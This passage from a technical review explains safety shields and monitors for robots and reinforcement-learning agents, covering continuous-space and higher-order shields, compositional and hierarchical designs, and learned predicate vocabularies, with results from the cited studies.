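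They also warn that a shortcut in the translation can make a shield more restrictive. In the table, a value of x above 2 leaves the robot all the options it has at 2, plus one more. An opponent trying to win would never choose such a value, so the translation can omit its row without changing who wins. But real surroundings produce such values, and the shield then treats 3 like 2 and may reject a safe answer.

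### A robot that measures with laser beams

Allowing rules as simple as "y must always be greater than the previous x" makes the general problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. But a robot's next position depends on its current one. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the difficulty when the current state and action fully determine the next values that matter. If x is the position and a is the change in position, the rule becomes "if x + a lies in region r, then the robot is in r at the next time step". With a finite number of regions, the problem is decidable again.

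The approach was tested on a simulated robot that navigates without a map, using 23 laser beams to measure the distance to obstacles. The rules contain no symbol for "near". If a beam of length l hits an obstacle at angle θ, the obstacle is l·|cos θ| to the side and l·|sin θ| ahead. If the sideways distance is at most half the robot's width, the robot's next step forward must end before the obstacle. The robot can therefore drive close alongside a wall without the shield intervening.

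Four trained programs collided in 1% to 4% of runs without a shield and in none with one, and their success rates barely changed. Kim and colleagues also tested a program without access to the laser readings, which only the shield could use. The shield cut its collisions from 78% of runs to none, but the program reached its target in only 40%, often because it moved back and forth until time ran out. A rule against repeating an action in the same place raised the success rate to 47%, and choosing the safe turn closest to the intended one then raised it to 69%.

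With the extra rule, about 1% of this program's runs still ended in a collision, because the beams didn't detect every obstacle. Kim and colleagues propose adding more beams. Another rule about the existing readings could not have helped, because those readings didn't include the missed obstacle.

The rule against repetition also shows why testing is not enough. The shield stores recent actions and blocks any new action that falls in the same cell of an action grid as one of them. With a memory of 100 steps and three cells, the robot ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test runs. With five cells this happened in 30 runs, and with 30 cells in none. But a logical check showed that the robot could still run out of actions with 30 cells. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the check may be too strict, because it includes states that the robot might never reach.

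### Finding out why no shield exists

When such a check fails, the designer has to find out whether the rules, the measurements or the assumptions about the surroundings are wrong. Rodríguez and colleagues compute explanations, which are short sequences of events that defeat the robot. An unconditional explanation is a fixed sequence that defeats the robot whatever it does. For the rules about x and y, the solver looks for values x₀ and x₁ such that every choice of y₀ and y₁ breaks a rule, and finds x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 2. The designer can tell from this sequence that the robot needs a value between 1 and 2, and can check whether y has to be a whole number.

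In a conditional explanation, later events depend on what the robot has done so far. Every set of safety rules without a shield has a conditional explanation of some length, but it may not have an unconditional one. Conditional explanations take much longer to compute. With the Boolean translation, a search over 10 steps took at most 0.03 seconds for unconditional explanations, but between six minutes and an hour and a half for conditional ones.

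In a drone example, one explanation has wind so strong that the drone hits an obstacle whatever it does. In another, the wind pushes the drone off course, the drone recovers, and the wind then pushes it harder in the opposite direction. Excluding sudden reversals from the model would remove only the second explanation, so the designer would also have to limit the wind's strength. If a shield then exists, its guarantee holds only while the real wind stays within both limits.

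### When position needs speed or acceleration beside it

A robot that can stop instantly can avoid a wall by monitoring its position alone. Once its braking is limited, the same position may be safe if the robot arrives slowly and hopeless if it arrives fast. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study rules about such rates of change, including speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. They calculate these rates from successive positions. If sₜ is the position at step t and Δ the time between steps, then

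speed = (sₜ − sₜ₋₁)/Δ, and acceleration = (sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂)/Δ².

A rule about speed involves two consecutive positions, one about acceleration three, and one about jerk four. A rule of order k involves k + 1 positions. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield that remembers k positions can enforce such a rule whenever any shield can, because the last of the k + 1 positions is the possible next one. They also prove that for every k from 2 upwards, some rules require remembering all k.

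Remembering positions is expensive. With 100 positions there are a million possible histories for a rule about jerk. If the robot can reach at most five positions from any other in one step, no more than 2,500 of them can occur. Cano and colleagues also save work by solving the rules in order. They first find the positions from which the robot can avoid the wall, then consider speeds only for those positions, and so on. They tested this on a vehicle approaching a wall, with a time limit of 60 seconds:

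| Grid and limits | Standard method | Direct method | Rules solved in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40, up to jerk | 39.7 s, 2,420 MB | 1.9 s, 220 MB | 1.4 s, 219 MB |
| 470 × 120, up to the rate of change of jerk | over 60 s | 48.1 s, 2,465 MB | 19.1 s, 956 MB |
| 540 × 120, same limits | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s, 883 MB |
| 540 × 120, looser limits and a faster vehicle | over 60 s | over 60 s | over 60 s |

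In the second and third rows, the lower-order rules eliminated almost 90% of the starting states at each later stage. In the last row they eliminated none, and all three methods ran out of time.

A designer who already has a speed sensor should usually use it instead of calculating speed from coarse positions. Suppose the mug robot drives at a steady 0.3 m/s and records its position every half second in cells of 10 cm. It covers 15 cm per step, so its recorded position advances alternately by one cell and two. Its calculated speed alternates between 0.2 and 0.4 m/s, and *fast* switches on and off although the actual speed never changes. The calculated acceleration alternates between 0.4 and −0.4 m/s² when it should be zero. Cano and colleagues leave open how such a discrete shield affects continuous movement.

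### Hazards without a good coordinate

Radius, energy and stopping distance all come from mechanics, so a designer knows what to calculate. Even for mechanical systems, this can be difficult. Brorholt and colleagues found no conserved quantity for the cart-pole, and they accept that some systems may need several transformations because no single one is perfect. Kim and colleagues consider writing reasonable and achievable rules a major obstacle to using their shields. It is less clear that a suitable formula exists for hazards such as "hot" and "fragile".

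A formula cannot add information that its inputs lack. Any coordinate that the mug robot calculates from distances and speeds has the same value whether the mug is empty or full of boiling tea. To distinguish these cases, the robot needs another sensor, and the rule has to refer to what that sensor measures.

For "hot", that sensor is a thermometer. Temperature is a number, so the designer could lower the speed limit gradually as the tea gets hotter, using one comparison instead of separate symbols for warm, hot and boiling. But somebody has to decide what speed is acceptable at each temperature, and that depends on how easily the tea spills and how badly it burns.

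"Fragile" is harder, because the robot can't measure how much force a glass withstands without risking breaking it. The designer could store each object's limit in a table and write one rule for all objects, "grip force below this object's limit". Checking the rule then takes only a comparison, but the robot has to recognise the object. If it mistakes a wine glass for a steel mug, the shield enforces the mug's limit and the glass breaks. Measuring the force more finely doesn't fix this classification error. Unrelated categories such as fragile, sharp and flammable also still multiply the number of labels.

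## The view that the vocabulary should be split into small or layered parts

On the fourth view, designers should keep every distinction that matters but spread them over several small models and never build a single large one, because labels multiply only when one automaton has to read them all. Designers can give each hazard or each robot its own model, which is known as composition. They can also use a hierarchy, in which the robot chooses its tasks with a coarse model and uses a finer one only where a task needs it.

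### One small model per hazard

Suppose the mug robot has four models, for collisions, spills, doors and its battery. Each has 50 states, and an action can lead from any state to five others. The four models have 200 states and 1,000 moves per action if they are kept separate. Their full product has 50⁴ = 6,250,000 states and 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion, moves per action. If collisions and doors turn out to affect each other, the designer can combine only those two models, which gives 2,500 + 50 + 50 = 2,600 states in total.

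Splitting the rules adds almost no overhead for a monitor. A run breaks a set of safety rules exactly when it breaks at least one of them, so the designer can use one automaton per rule and raise the alarm when any automaton rejects. The ten unrelated "after p, never q" rules then need ten automata with two non-rejecting states each, instead of one with 1,024.

The vocabulary has to be split by hazard rather than by sensor. The risk of a scald depends on both how hot the tea is and how close somebody is. If one automaton reads only the temperature and another reads only *near*, neither can express a rule that combines them, and the scald is a hidden hazard again even though the robot measures both. The automaton for scalds must read both propositions, so small vocabularies will often overlap.

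### Two safe shields and no safe action

A shield must always leave the robot something to do, and this makes shields harder to split than monitors. Suppose a narrow passage leads from the kitchen to the hall. The robot can't reverse, so at each step it either waits or drives on. It has two rules:

- Never stop in the passage, because people need to get through.
- Never drive onto a wet floor.

Somebody has just mopped the hall. The designer has computed one shield for each rule, and neither model includes the other rule.

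| The robot is in | Passage shield permits | Floor shield permits | Both permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the kitchen | wait, drive on | wait, drive on | wait, drive on |
| the passage | drive on | wait | nothing |

Each shield is correct for its own rule and always allows at least one action. But once the robot enters the passage, it has to break one of the rules.

The designer repairs this by continuing the backward calculation, removing every state without a common action as a violation and then every action that could lead there. This removes the passage, so in the kitchen the robot may only wait. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* that if each shield was as permissive as possible for its own rule, the repaired shield is as permissive as possible for both rules together.

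However, the repair needs a model that contains both the passage and the wet floor. The rules Corsi and colleagues study all concern the same grid, so combining them adds no states. The mug robot's four models have different variables, so a complete repair could require all 6,250,000 states again.

### Rules that change while the robot moves

Once the hall is dry, the floor rule no longer restricts the robot. Corsi and colleagues deal with such changes by computing one shield per rule in advance. While the robot runs, their method combines the shields for the rules that currently apply and removes any dead ends.

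They tested it on a simulated vehicle that can see obstacles only within a square around it. The coarsest of their three grids divides this square into 400 positions, each of which may hold an obstacle. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements of obstacles, far too many to compute a shield for each, but the method needs only 400 shields, one per position. In 70 random navigation problems per grid, combining shields was almost always faster than computing a new one, and on the finest grid it was up to five times faster.

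Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. In the model, the vehicle makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds, so a real vehicle would often have to stop or slow down while it waited for the update.

The vehicle must also avoid positions where its next shield would have no safe action, for instance because an obstacle has just come into view. The method therefore treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle. As the vehicle moves, some of that space turns out to be free, so the next shield always has a safe action. In tests with stationary obstacles, the vehicle never collided but sometimes got stuck. Corsi and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work.

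### Promises between shields

Designers can often avoid a joint model by using assume-guarantee reasoning, which means deciding in advance which shield is responsible for what. In the passage example, the floor shield could guarantee that the robot stays out of the passage while the hall is wet, even though its own rule doesn't require this. It can enforce this alone, because the robot can always wait in the kitchen. The passage shield can then be designed around that guarantee, so the conflict never arises. This assumes that nobody mops the hall while the robot is already in the passage.

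*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) applies this splitting to groups of agents that each see only part of the system. The agents' shields can't conflict, since each one restricts only its own agent, but an agent may have no safe shield.

Their smallest example works like two robots at a doorway wide enough for only one, where each robot observes only its own position. Standing in the doorway is safe if the other robot is elsewhere, but if both shields permitted it for that reason, both robots could enter at once. A shield must therefore count a situation as safe only if it is safe for every possible value of the variables the shield can't observe. Under this condition, neither robot may ever use the doorway. But if the first robot is guaranteed to stay out, the second can use it freely.

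The general method puts the agents in a fixed order:

1. Choose a promise φᵢ for each agent i, so that all the promises together imply the overall safety rule.
2. Compute a shield that enforces φ₁ without any assumptions.
3. For each later agent i, remove from the model all behaviour that the promises φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁ exclude. Then compute a shield for φᵢ that uses only what agent i can see.
4. Run all the shields at once. They don't need to communicate.

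Brorholt and colleagues prove that the resulting shields enforce the overall rule if they all exist and are compatible. The fixed order prevents circular promises. For example, two robots carrying a table might each promise to hold up its end for as long as the other does. If both let go at the same moment, the table falls even though neither has broken its promise.

One of the two test systems is a line of cars. Once per second, each car speeds up, slows down or keeps its speed. It measures its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The gap must stay above 0 and below 200 m. A crash brings both cars to a standstill. A car in the middle can't prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after such a crash it can no longer control the gap in front. It therefore has no safe shield of its own unless the car behind is guaranteed not to hit it, so the guarantees are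 established from the back of the line to the front.

The other system is a chemical plant with ten connected tanks. No tank may overflow, and the two that supply consumers must never run dry. One of these two can't guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier may deliver less than flows out. Every tank therefore guarantees that it never runs dry.

| System | One joint shield | Separate shields |
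|---|---|---|
| 3 cars, gap below 50 m | 78 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 3 cars, gap below 200 m | less than 3% complete after 12 hours | 6.5 seconds |
| 10 cars, gap below 200 m | out of reach | 6.5 seconds |
| Chemical plant | out of reach | under 1 second |

The time for ten cars is the same as for three because the cars have identical tasks and can share one shield. In the plant, two kinds of shield were enough for all ten tanks. A group of robots with different tasks would benefit less.

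The promises can make the shields stricter than the overall rule. In the plant, the rule allowed eight of the ten tanks to run dry, but the promises did not. Brorholt and colleagues chose all the promises by hand and call finding them "an art". Both of their systems also have a natural order, but if two robots each need a promise from the other at the same moment, the method can't start until the designer finds a promise that one of them can keep unconditionally.

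### Splitting a map when the robot doesn't know where it is

Small models help even more when a robot is unsure of its position, because its shield has to work with the set of places where the robot might be. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, which is about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ for 65 states and about 1.4 × 10¹¹ for 37 states.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide a grid of eight by eight squares into quadrants and compute a shield for each. The robot has to reach an exit without entering a trap, and it can't see which square it is in. Each part also includes the squares just across its border, so its shield can block a step into a trap there. Once the robot has crossed the border, the neighbouring shield takes over. When the robot might be in several quadrants, it may take only the actions that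 all their shields permit.

| Task and grid width | States, whole model | Time, whole model | States, one part | Time, all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid traps, 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Avoid traps, 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Avoid traps, 20 | 401 | over 100,000 s | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Evade a faster robot, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercept a robot, 16 | 49,235 | over 100,000 s | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

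Carr and colleagues report that splitting lets them shield environments two orders of magnitude larger. The gain is smaller among the models whose sizes they list, where the largest they could shield as a whole had 10,368 states and the largest they could shield in parts had 49,235. On the smallest grid, splitting took longer.

Learning programs broke the safety rule 3,153 times on average without a shield, and never with either split shields or a shield for the whole model. During training, 75% of runs succeeded under the split shields, compared with 90% under the whole-model shield. After training, 95% succeeded under each.

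The safety proof doesn't guarantee that the robot always has a permitted action. Suppose the robot could be in either of two quadrants. If one quadrant's shield permits only a step left and the other's permits only a step right, no action is permitted by both, as in the passage. A shield for the whole grid would have kept the robot from becoming uncertain in that way.

### A coarse model with finer ones inside

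In a hierarchy, the robot can use large cells for most decisions and small ones where precision matters. The corridor robot's designer could keep the 1 m cells and divide only the one next to the wall into 10 cm cells. This gives 14 cells instead of 50, and the robot may still advance from 0.9 m, which is the best possible result. The designer needs to know which metre to divide, but not exactly where the safe region ends.

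*REBA* (Sridharan, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015) describes an architecture that switches to a finer model automatically. A robot that moves objects around an office building plans with a coarse model of rooms and objects, then carries out each step with a fine model that divides the rooms into cells. The fine model is a formal refinement of the coarse one, with several fine states for each coarse state.

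For example, the robot has to fetch a robotics textbook, and it knows that textbooks are usually in the main library. The coarse plan is to go there, pick up the book and bring it back. For the first step, the robot reasons in detail only about the cells it has to pass through and ignores the book. If it searches the library and doesn't find the book, it concludes that the book was never there and tries the auxiliary library.

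Zooming can make the models much smaller. If there are four rooms of 100 cells each, and the robot and five books can each be in any cell, the full fine model has 400⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, states. The coarse model has 4⁶, or 4,096. A fine model of a step between two rooms needs only the robot's position, so it has 200 states.

The fine model works with probabilities, but the coarse one doesn't. When the robot considers a statement more than 90% likely, it passes it up to the coarse model as certain. This is reasonable when the robot is looking for books, because it can revise a wrong conclusion later. But if a plan relies on ten independent statements that are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about 35%. A robot can't undo a scald, so a safety automaton should not treat *near* as false just because probably nobody is there.

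### Layered task specifications

The rules can also have layers. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, Luo and Liu (2024) write a separate formula for each subtask and use the completed subtasks as propositions in the formula one level up. They compared these layered specifications with single flat formulas for three office jobs: emptying a paper bin, distributing documents, and a mixed job that includes taking photographs, delivering a document and guiding a visitor.

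| Jobs in the specification | Flat automaton, states | Flat automaton, transitions | Layered automata, total states | Layered automata, total transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin | 17 | 39 | 12 | 13 |
| Documents | 56 | 326 | 20 | 31 |
| Mixed | 180 | 1,749 | 30 | 49 |
| Bin and documents | 868 | 12,654 | 36 | 49 |
| Documents and mixed | 6,056 | 325,745 | 54 | 85 |
| All three | not finished in one hour | not finished in one hour | 70 | 112 |

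When jobs are combined in a flat automaton, their state counts nearly multiply. The flat automaton for the bin and the documents has 868 states, compared with 17 × 56 = 952 for the full product. In a layered automaton the counts are added, so the same two jobs need 12 + 20 states plus four that record which jobs are finished, or 36 in total. All three jobs need 12 + 20 + 30 states plus eight for that record, or 70 in total.

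Luo and Liu used the layered specification to compute a plan for all three jobs and six robots in about 90 seconds. When they merged most of the layers, the total number of states rose from 70 to 261 and the planner no longer finished within an hour. Layered formulas were also easier to read. In a survey with 20 usable responses, participants matched 86.3% of layered formulas to the right description, but only 65.0% of flat ones. They also answered faster with layered formulas, taking 47 seconds on average instead of 78.

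Layers don't always reduce the number of states. In *Decomposition-based Hierarchical Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) report that the number fell from 387 to 33 for one warehouse task but rose from 12 to 20 for another. They attribute the reductions mainly to rules about order. If four items must come before three others, a flat formula needs a constraint for each of the 12 pairs, while a layered one needs a single constraint between the two groups.

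These savings don't carry over directly to safety rules, because the layered and flat formulas are not equivalent. Layered specifications often express order with "eventually", written F, where flat ones use "until", written U. The formula F(wash ∧ F salad) requires the robot to wash its gripper and touch the salad at that point or later. It also accepts a robot that touches the salad, washes, and then touches the salad again. The formula ¬salad U wash forbids touching the salad before washing. A designer who wants to prevent contamination needs this second formula, which a layered specification can also include.

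A general safety rule also fits poorly into a single subtask. In the combined office specification, the rule against carrying documents through public areas is repeated in each of the four document deliveries, and a designer could easily forget it in a fifth. A rule that must always hold, such as the one about *near* and *fast*, belongs in a shield that runs during every subtask and between them.

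### What makes a coarse step safe

A coarse plan can be safe even when its execution is not. Suppose the mug robot plans to go from the kitchen to the living room and is allowed to enter both rooms. The kitchen is empty, so the kitchen shield permits full speed up to the door, but somebody is sitting 1.5 m beyond it. The robot then enters the living room at full speed with a person in the middle distance band, which the original shield never allows.

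To rule this out, the designer can define an entry set for each coarse cell, which contains the detailed states in which the robot may arrive there. Let E(A) be the entry set of cell A, and suppose that the coarse model says a step from A can end in any of the cells B₁ to Bₖ. The step is safe if the fine controller does the following from every state in E(A):

1. It keeps the robot in safe states during the whole step, and not only at its end.
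2. It ends the step in one of the cells B₁ to Bₖ. The coarse model must therefore list every possible outcome, including failures such as a blocked door.
3. It arrives in a state that belongs to the entry set of that cell.

If the robot starts in an entry set, it is in another one after the first step, and the same argument applies to each later step. The whole plan is therefore safe, however long it is. Whole rooms need the same cautious labels as smaller cells.

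Crossing every doorway slowly is a sufficient entry condition for the mug robot, because a slow robot has a permitted action at any distance from a person. Each room's shield can assume that the robot enters slowly and must guarantee that it leaves slowly. The shields depend on each other only for what happened earlier, so their guarantees aren't circular in the way the table carriers' were.

Planning methods often neglect the connection between the layers. Luo and colleagues warn that without a suitable interface, the low-level controllers may be unable to carry out a high-level plan. Wei, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Hierarchical Temporal Logic Task and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems*, avoid the problem by searching for the tasks and the movements together. They cover the possible arm positions with collision-free regions, and all positions within each region have the same label. The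 product of these regions with the layered task specification contains only movements the arms can make.

They used this method for four robot arms with 28 joints in total. In *Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planning via Graphs of Convex Sets*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to tasks with deadlines. They build the automaton from small templates and plan movements for a simulated humanoid with 30 degrees of freedom.

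Both planners compute a single path through known surroundings. A shield must account for anything a person might do along the way. This is a much larger problem, and neither study shows that it can be solved for so many joints.

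## The view that learned models should propose the predicates

Someone still has to write a vocabulary that is split into parts. In the work described so far, engineers either chose the propositions or listed the quantities from which a computer could derive them. Engineers can manage this for an airport robot that measures lamps. But a home robot may come across a candle, an aquarium, a walking frame and a sleeping cat in one afternoon, and no engineer can list everything that might matter there. Supporters of learned vocabularies want to take the predicates from recorded behaviour and from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on text or images.

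Some requirements are also easy to put into words but hard to define by measurement. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against pointing a knife at a person, which an engineer can't easily turn into a formula over camera images.

### Predicate invention as a loop

Predicate invention is the automatic construction of predicates from data. Researchers developed it mainly for planning, where a robot needs symbols to work out which actions to take and in what order. A typical system works as follows:

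1. Propose candidate predicates.
2. Write or train a classifier for each one, which determines from the robot's data whether the predicate is true.
3. Score sets of candidates by how well a planner works with them.
4. Keep the best set, and repeat the process if new data arrive.

*Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early version of this approach. In bilevel planning, one program finds a sequence of actions using only symbols, and another then finds the exact grasps and positions. According to *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the 2023 system built its candidate predicates from a fixed grammar. It scored each set of predicates by whether a planner using it could reproduce the demonstrated plans, and by how few states the planner had to examine. The search started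 with no invented predicates, repeatedly added the candidate that improved the score most, and stopped when no candidate improved it.

### ExoPredicator

Newer systems use a language model to propose the candidates. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this for processes that continue without the robot, such as water heating in a kettle. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is given a recorded run, proposes concepts that matter for the task, and then writes each one as a short Python function. The simulator supplies every object feature the functions need, so the robot doesn't have to recognise anything in an image.

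The system also learns causal processes, such as "if the tap is on and a jug stays under it, the jug becomes full after about 33 time steps". It looks for the set of predicates Ψ that maximises

p(data | L(Ψ)) · p(L(Ψ)) · p(Ψ),

where L(Ψ) is the set of processes learned with those predicates. The first factor rewards accurate predictions of the recorded runs, and the other two favour simple processes and few predicates. The paper's appendix describes the selection differently, as a planning score like that of Silver and colleagues.

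Liang and colleagues trained the system on one or two tasks in each of five simulated domains, with one demonstration per task and some further practice. They then tested it on 50 new tasks with more objects or harder goals, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

| Domain | Invented predicates | Success | With handwritten predicates and processes | Without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
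| Filling cups with coffee | jug is filled | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Watering plants from a jug of the same colour | colours match | 93.3% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Boiling water without spilling any | jug is full, jug is hot, nothing is spilling | 92.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Toppling dominoes | domino is not immovable | 98.7% | 97.3% | 62.0% |
| Blowing a ball through a maze with fans | fan faces a given side | 97.3% | 97.3% | 0% |

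The 62% in the domino domain is misleading. Some tasks there are impossible, and a robot passes those by classifying them as impossible. The robot without learning classified most tasks that way, so it was often right for the wrong reason.

A vision-language model that planned directly from images did well only where the new tasks closely resembled the demonstration. A reinforcement-learning program did not reach a high success rate even with 1,000 times as much practice.

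These results suggest that a robot needs few new symbols for a narrow task, since one to three per domain were enough. But each robot started with a supplied list of basic predicates, such as whether it was holding an object.

In the boiling domain, water spills if the tap runs with no jug under it or with a full jug under it, but the system learned only the first cause. Two of its design choices probably contributed. The system allows only one process for each effect, so it needs a single predicate that covers both causes, such as "no jug is under the tap, or the jug there is full". The handwritten vocabulary includes that predicate, but the instructions to the language model forbid combining predicates with "and" or "or".

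The instructions also forbid predicates based on distance or proximity, unless the data already include that relation as a feature. So the system could not have invented *near*, the mug robot's most important proposition.

### UniPred

UniPred, Wang and colleagues' system, trains neural network classifiers, so it can work from camera images. Because it has no examples labelled "true" or "false" for a new predicate, it uses the language model GPT-4o to propose how each action changes the predicate: +1 if the action makes it true, −1 if it makes it false, and 0 if it has no effect. For *hand empty*, picking up a toy gets −1, putting it down gets +1 and pushing a box gets 0. UniPred then trains the network so that its outputs fit this pattern in the demonstrations.

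Incorrect proposals lead to contradictions. Suppose GPT-4o also gives −1 to putting a toy down. The network must then output "false" just after the robot picks the toy up and "true" just before it puts the toy down. The state is the same at both moments, so no network can satisfy both requirements, and the training error stays high. UniPred converts the error into a score from 0 to 100 and sends it to the language model, which uses it to make better proposals. Candidates with a low error go into a pool, from which UniPred selects the final set using the planning score of Silver and colleagues.

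Wang and colleagues compared UniPred with IVNTR, an earlier method that searches for the effects of actions without a language model. The table gives success rates on new tasks:

| Simulated domain | Demonstrations | UniPred | IVNTR | UniPred, learning time | IVNTR, learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 500 | 95.2% | 94.0% | 20 min | 85 min |
| Stacking blocks | 500 | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68 min | 216 min |
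| Choosing tools | 500 | 100% | 100% | 196 min | 753 min |
| Packing boxes | 50 | 100% | 0% | 61 min | none given |
| Cleaning a table | 50 | 93.4% | 0% | 13 min | none given |

IVNTR failed in the last two domains because it could not use conditions about all objects of a kind, such as "no toy is on the table", which must be true before the robot wipes. With UniPred's selection method, IVNTR reached 91.6% in the table-cleaning domain. Two neural networks that imitated the demonstrations directly did not exceed 39% on new tasks in any domain.

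On a real robot arm, Wang and colleagues used 20 demonstrations for each of two tasks, cleaning a table and retrieving objects from clutter. UniPred planned correctly from images in 92% and 98% of the test cases. The arm scored 0.78 and 0.87 when carrying out the plans, where 1 means success at the first attempt every time. A person choosing the actions for the same arm scored 0.87 and 0.95.

Vocabulary size also affected planning in the experiments. In the satellite domain, planning failed when UniPred accepted too few predicates, and the success rate approached 100% when it accepted four. Accepting more only lengthened the learning time.

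The classifiers are not reliable enough for a safety automaton. Wang and colleagues tested two of them on 100 images each, with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. After training on artificially varied copies of the demonstrations, the classifier for *in box* was right in 97% of the images and the one for *hand empty* in 88%. If a classifier for *near* were wrong as often as the one for *hand empty*, the robot might speed up beside a person.

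### How a planning score drops the symbol a safety rule needs

According to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), building a symbolic abstraction starts with the conditions that distinguish task-relevant states. A planning score follows this principle, but a condition can matter for safety without affecting the task.

Suppose the mug robot learns from ten demonstrations in which it picks up a container, carries it to a table and puts it down. Six of the containers are closed and four are open. The operator moved slowly every time, and nothing spilled. The candidate predicates are *holding*, *at table* and *open*. An action's preconditions are the predicates that were true before it in every demonstration. In this simplified version of the score, each demonstrated step missing from the plan adds ten points and each state the planner examines adds one, so a lower score is better.

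| Invented predicates | Plan found | Steps missing | States examined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | put down | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| *holding* | pick up, put down | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| *holding*, *at table* | pick up, carry, put down | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| *holding*, *at table*, *open* | pick up, carry, put down | 0 | 3 | 3 |

*Open* was true in only four demonstrations, so it never becomes a precondition, and no action changes it. Adding it leaves the score at 3, and the search ends without including it.

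The designer now wants the rule "never move fast while holding an open container", or G((holding ∧ open) → ¬fast), with *fast* taken from the speedometer. Without *open*, rushing with a closed flask and rushing with a full, open mug produce the same label word, so the spill is a hidden hazard. Adding a thousand careful demonstrations would leave the scores tied. A better language model might propose *open* sooner, but the search would still discard it.

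A planning score can reward a predicate about danger if the danger prevents the robot from completing its task. In ExoPredicator's boiling domain, a spill makes the goal unreachable, which probably explains why the system kept "nothing is spilling". But a scald doesn't stop the mug robot from delivering the mug, so a planning score might not reward a predicate about scalding.

### Scoring harm as well as success

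A safety-aware score could add a penalty whenever the vocabulary merges a harmful run with a harmless one. Let M(Ψ) be the number of such pairs for the set of predicates Ψ, J(Ψ) the planning score, and λ the weight of the penalty:

J′(Ψ) = J(Ψ) + λ · M(Ψ).

A pair of runs, one harmful and one harmless, counts as merged if the harmless run's label word begins with the harmful run's label word up to the moment of harm. Any safety automaton that rejects the harmful run by that moment must then also reject the harmless one.

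Suppose the designer adds two simulated runs in which the robot rushes and spills from an open mug, and three in which it rushes harmlessly with a closed flask. Without *open*, all five have the same label word, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 merged pairs. With λ = 1, the total is 3 + 6 = 9 without *open* and 3 with it, so the search keeps *open*.

If M(Ψ) is zero, some safety automaton can reject every recorded harmful run and accept every harmless one, but it may still be useless. If both spills happened on a Tuesday and the other runs didn't, the predicate "it is Tuesday" would separate the harmful runs from the harmless ones just as well. The designer should therefore test the chosen predicates on runs not used in the search. The penalty also requires examples of harm, which should come from simulations or past accidents rather than from experiments on people.

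*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison for failed actions. The system invents a predicate only if its current vocabulary cannot explain why one attempt at a skill succeeded and another failed, or cannot distinguish their effects. It shows both attempts to a foundation model and asks for a predicate that separates them. It then scores the candidate on all recorded attempts. The learned model should allow every attempt that succeeded and none that failed. The robot deliberately collects both successful and failed attempts.

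SkillWrapper's method would be close to the proposed penalty if it used "harmful" and "harmless" in place of "failed" and "successful". As it stands, it counts a delivery that scalds somebody as a success. It also relies on deliberately collecting failures, which is acceptable when a robot is learning to stack blocks but not when the failures are burns.

Ye and colleagues do use labels about safety. People write the rules and name the predicates, and each training image has a label for whether it satisfies a rule. For example, a rule might forbid leaving a fragile cup near the edge of a table. One classifier estimates the probability that the cup is fragile, another estimates the probability that it is near the edge, and the system multiplies the two. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, the estimated probability that the rule is broken is 0.72. When this estimate disagrees with the label, training adjusts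 both classifiers. The robot therefore learns to recognise predicates that people have already chosen. Ye and colleagues want people to choose them because they think the responsible institution should decide what counts as safe.

Another option is to make harm count as a planning failure. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) adds a danger counter to the planning state and accepts a plan only if the counter is still zero at the end. With this counter, the predicate *open* could improve the planning score in the mug example, because the planner would need it to avoid spills. But someone must first specify which events increase the counter.

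### A new vocabulary for each scene

Language models can also write safety rules. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), people state rules in English and GPT-4 translates them into temporal logic using seven fixed predicates, such as *is open* and *is in*. An expert checks the formulas. An automaton then blocks any action that would break a rule, and the language model controlling the robot receives an explanation and plans again.

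The researchers tested this on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot entered rooms, and the other also covered objects.

| Method | Runs without a violation, rooms | Runs without a violation, objects |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 38% | 30% |
| Rules given to the language model in English | 56% | 56% |
| Automaton, formulas not checked | 84% | 94% |
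| Automaton, formulas checked by an expert | 100% | 100% |

The 100% means that the robot obeyed all the checked formulas in a simulator that supplied the correct value of every proposition. The figure does not account for dangers that no formula covered.

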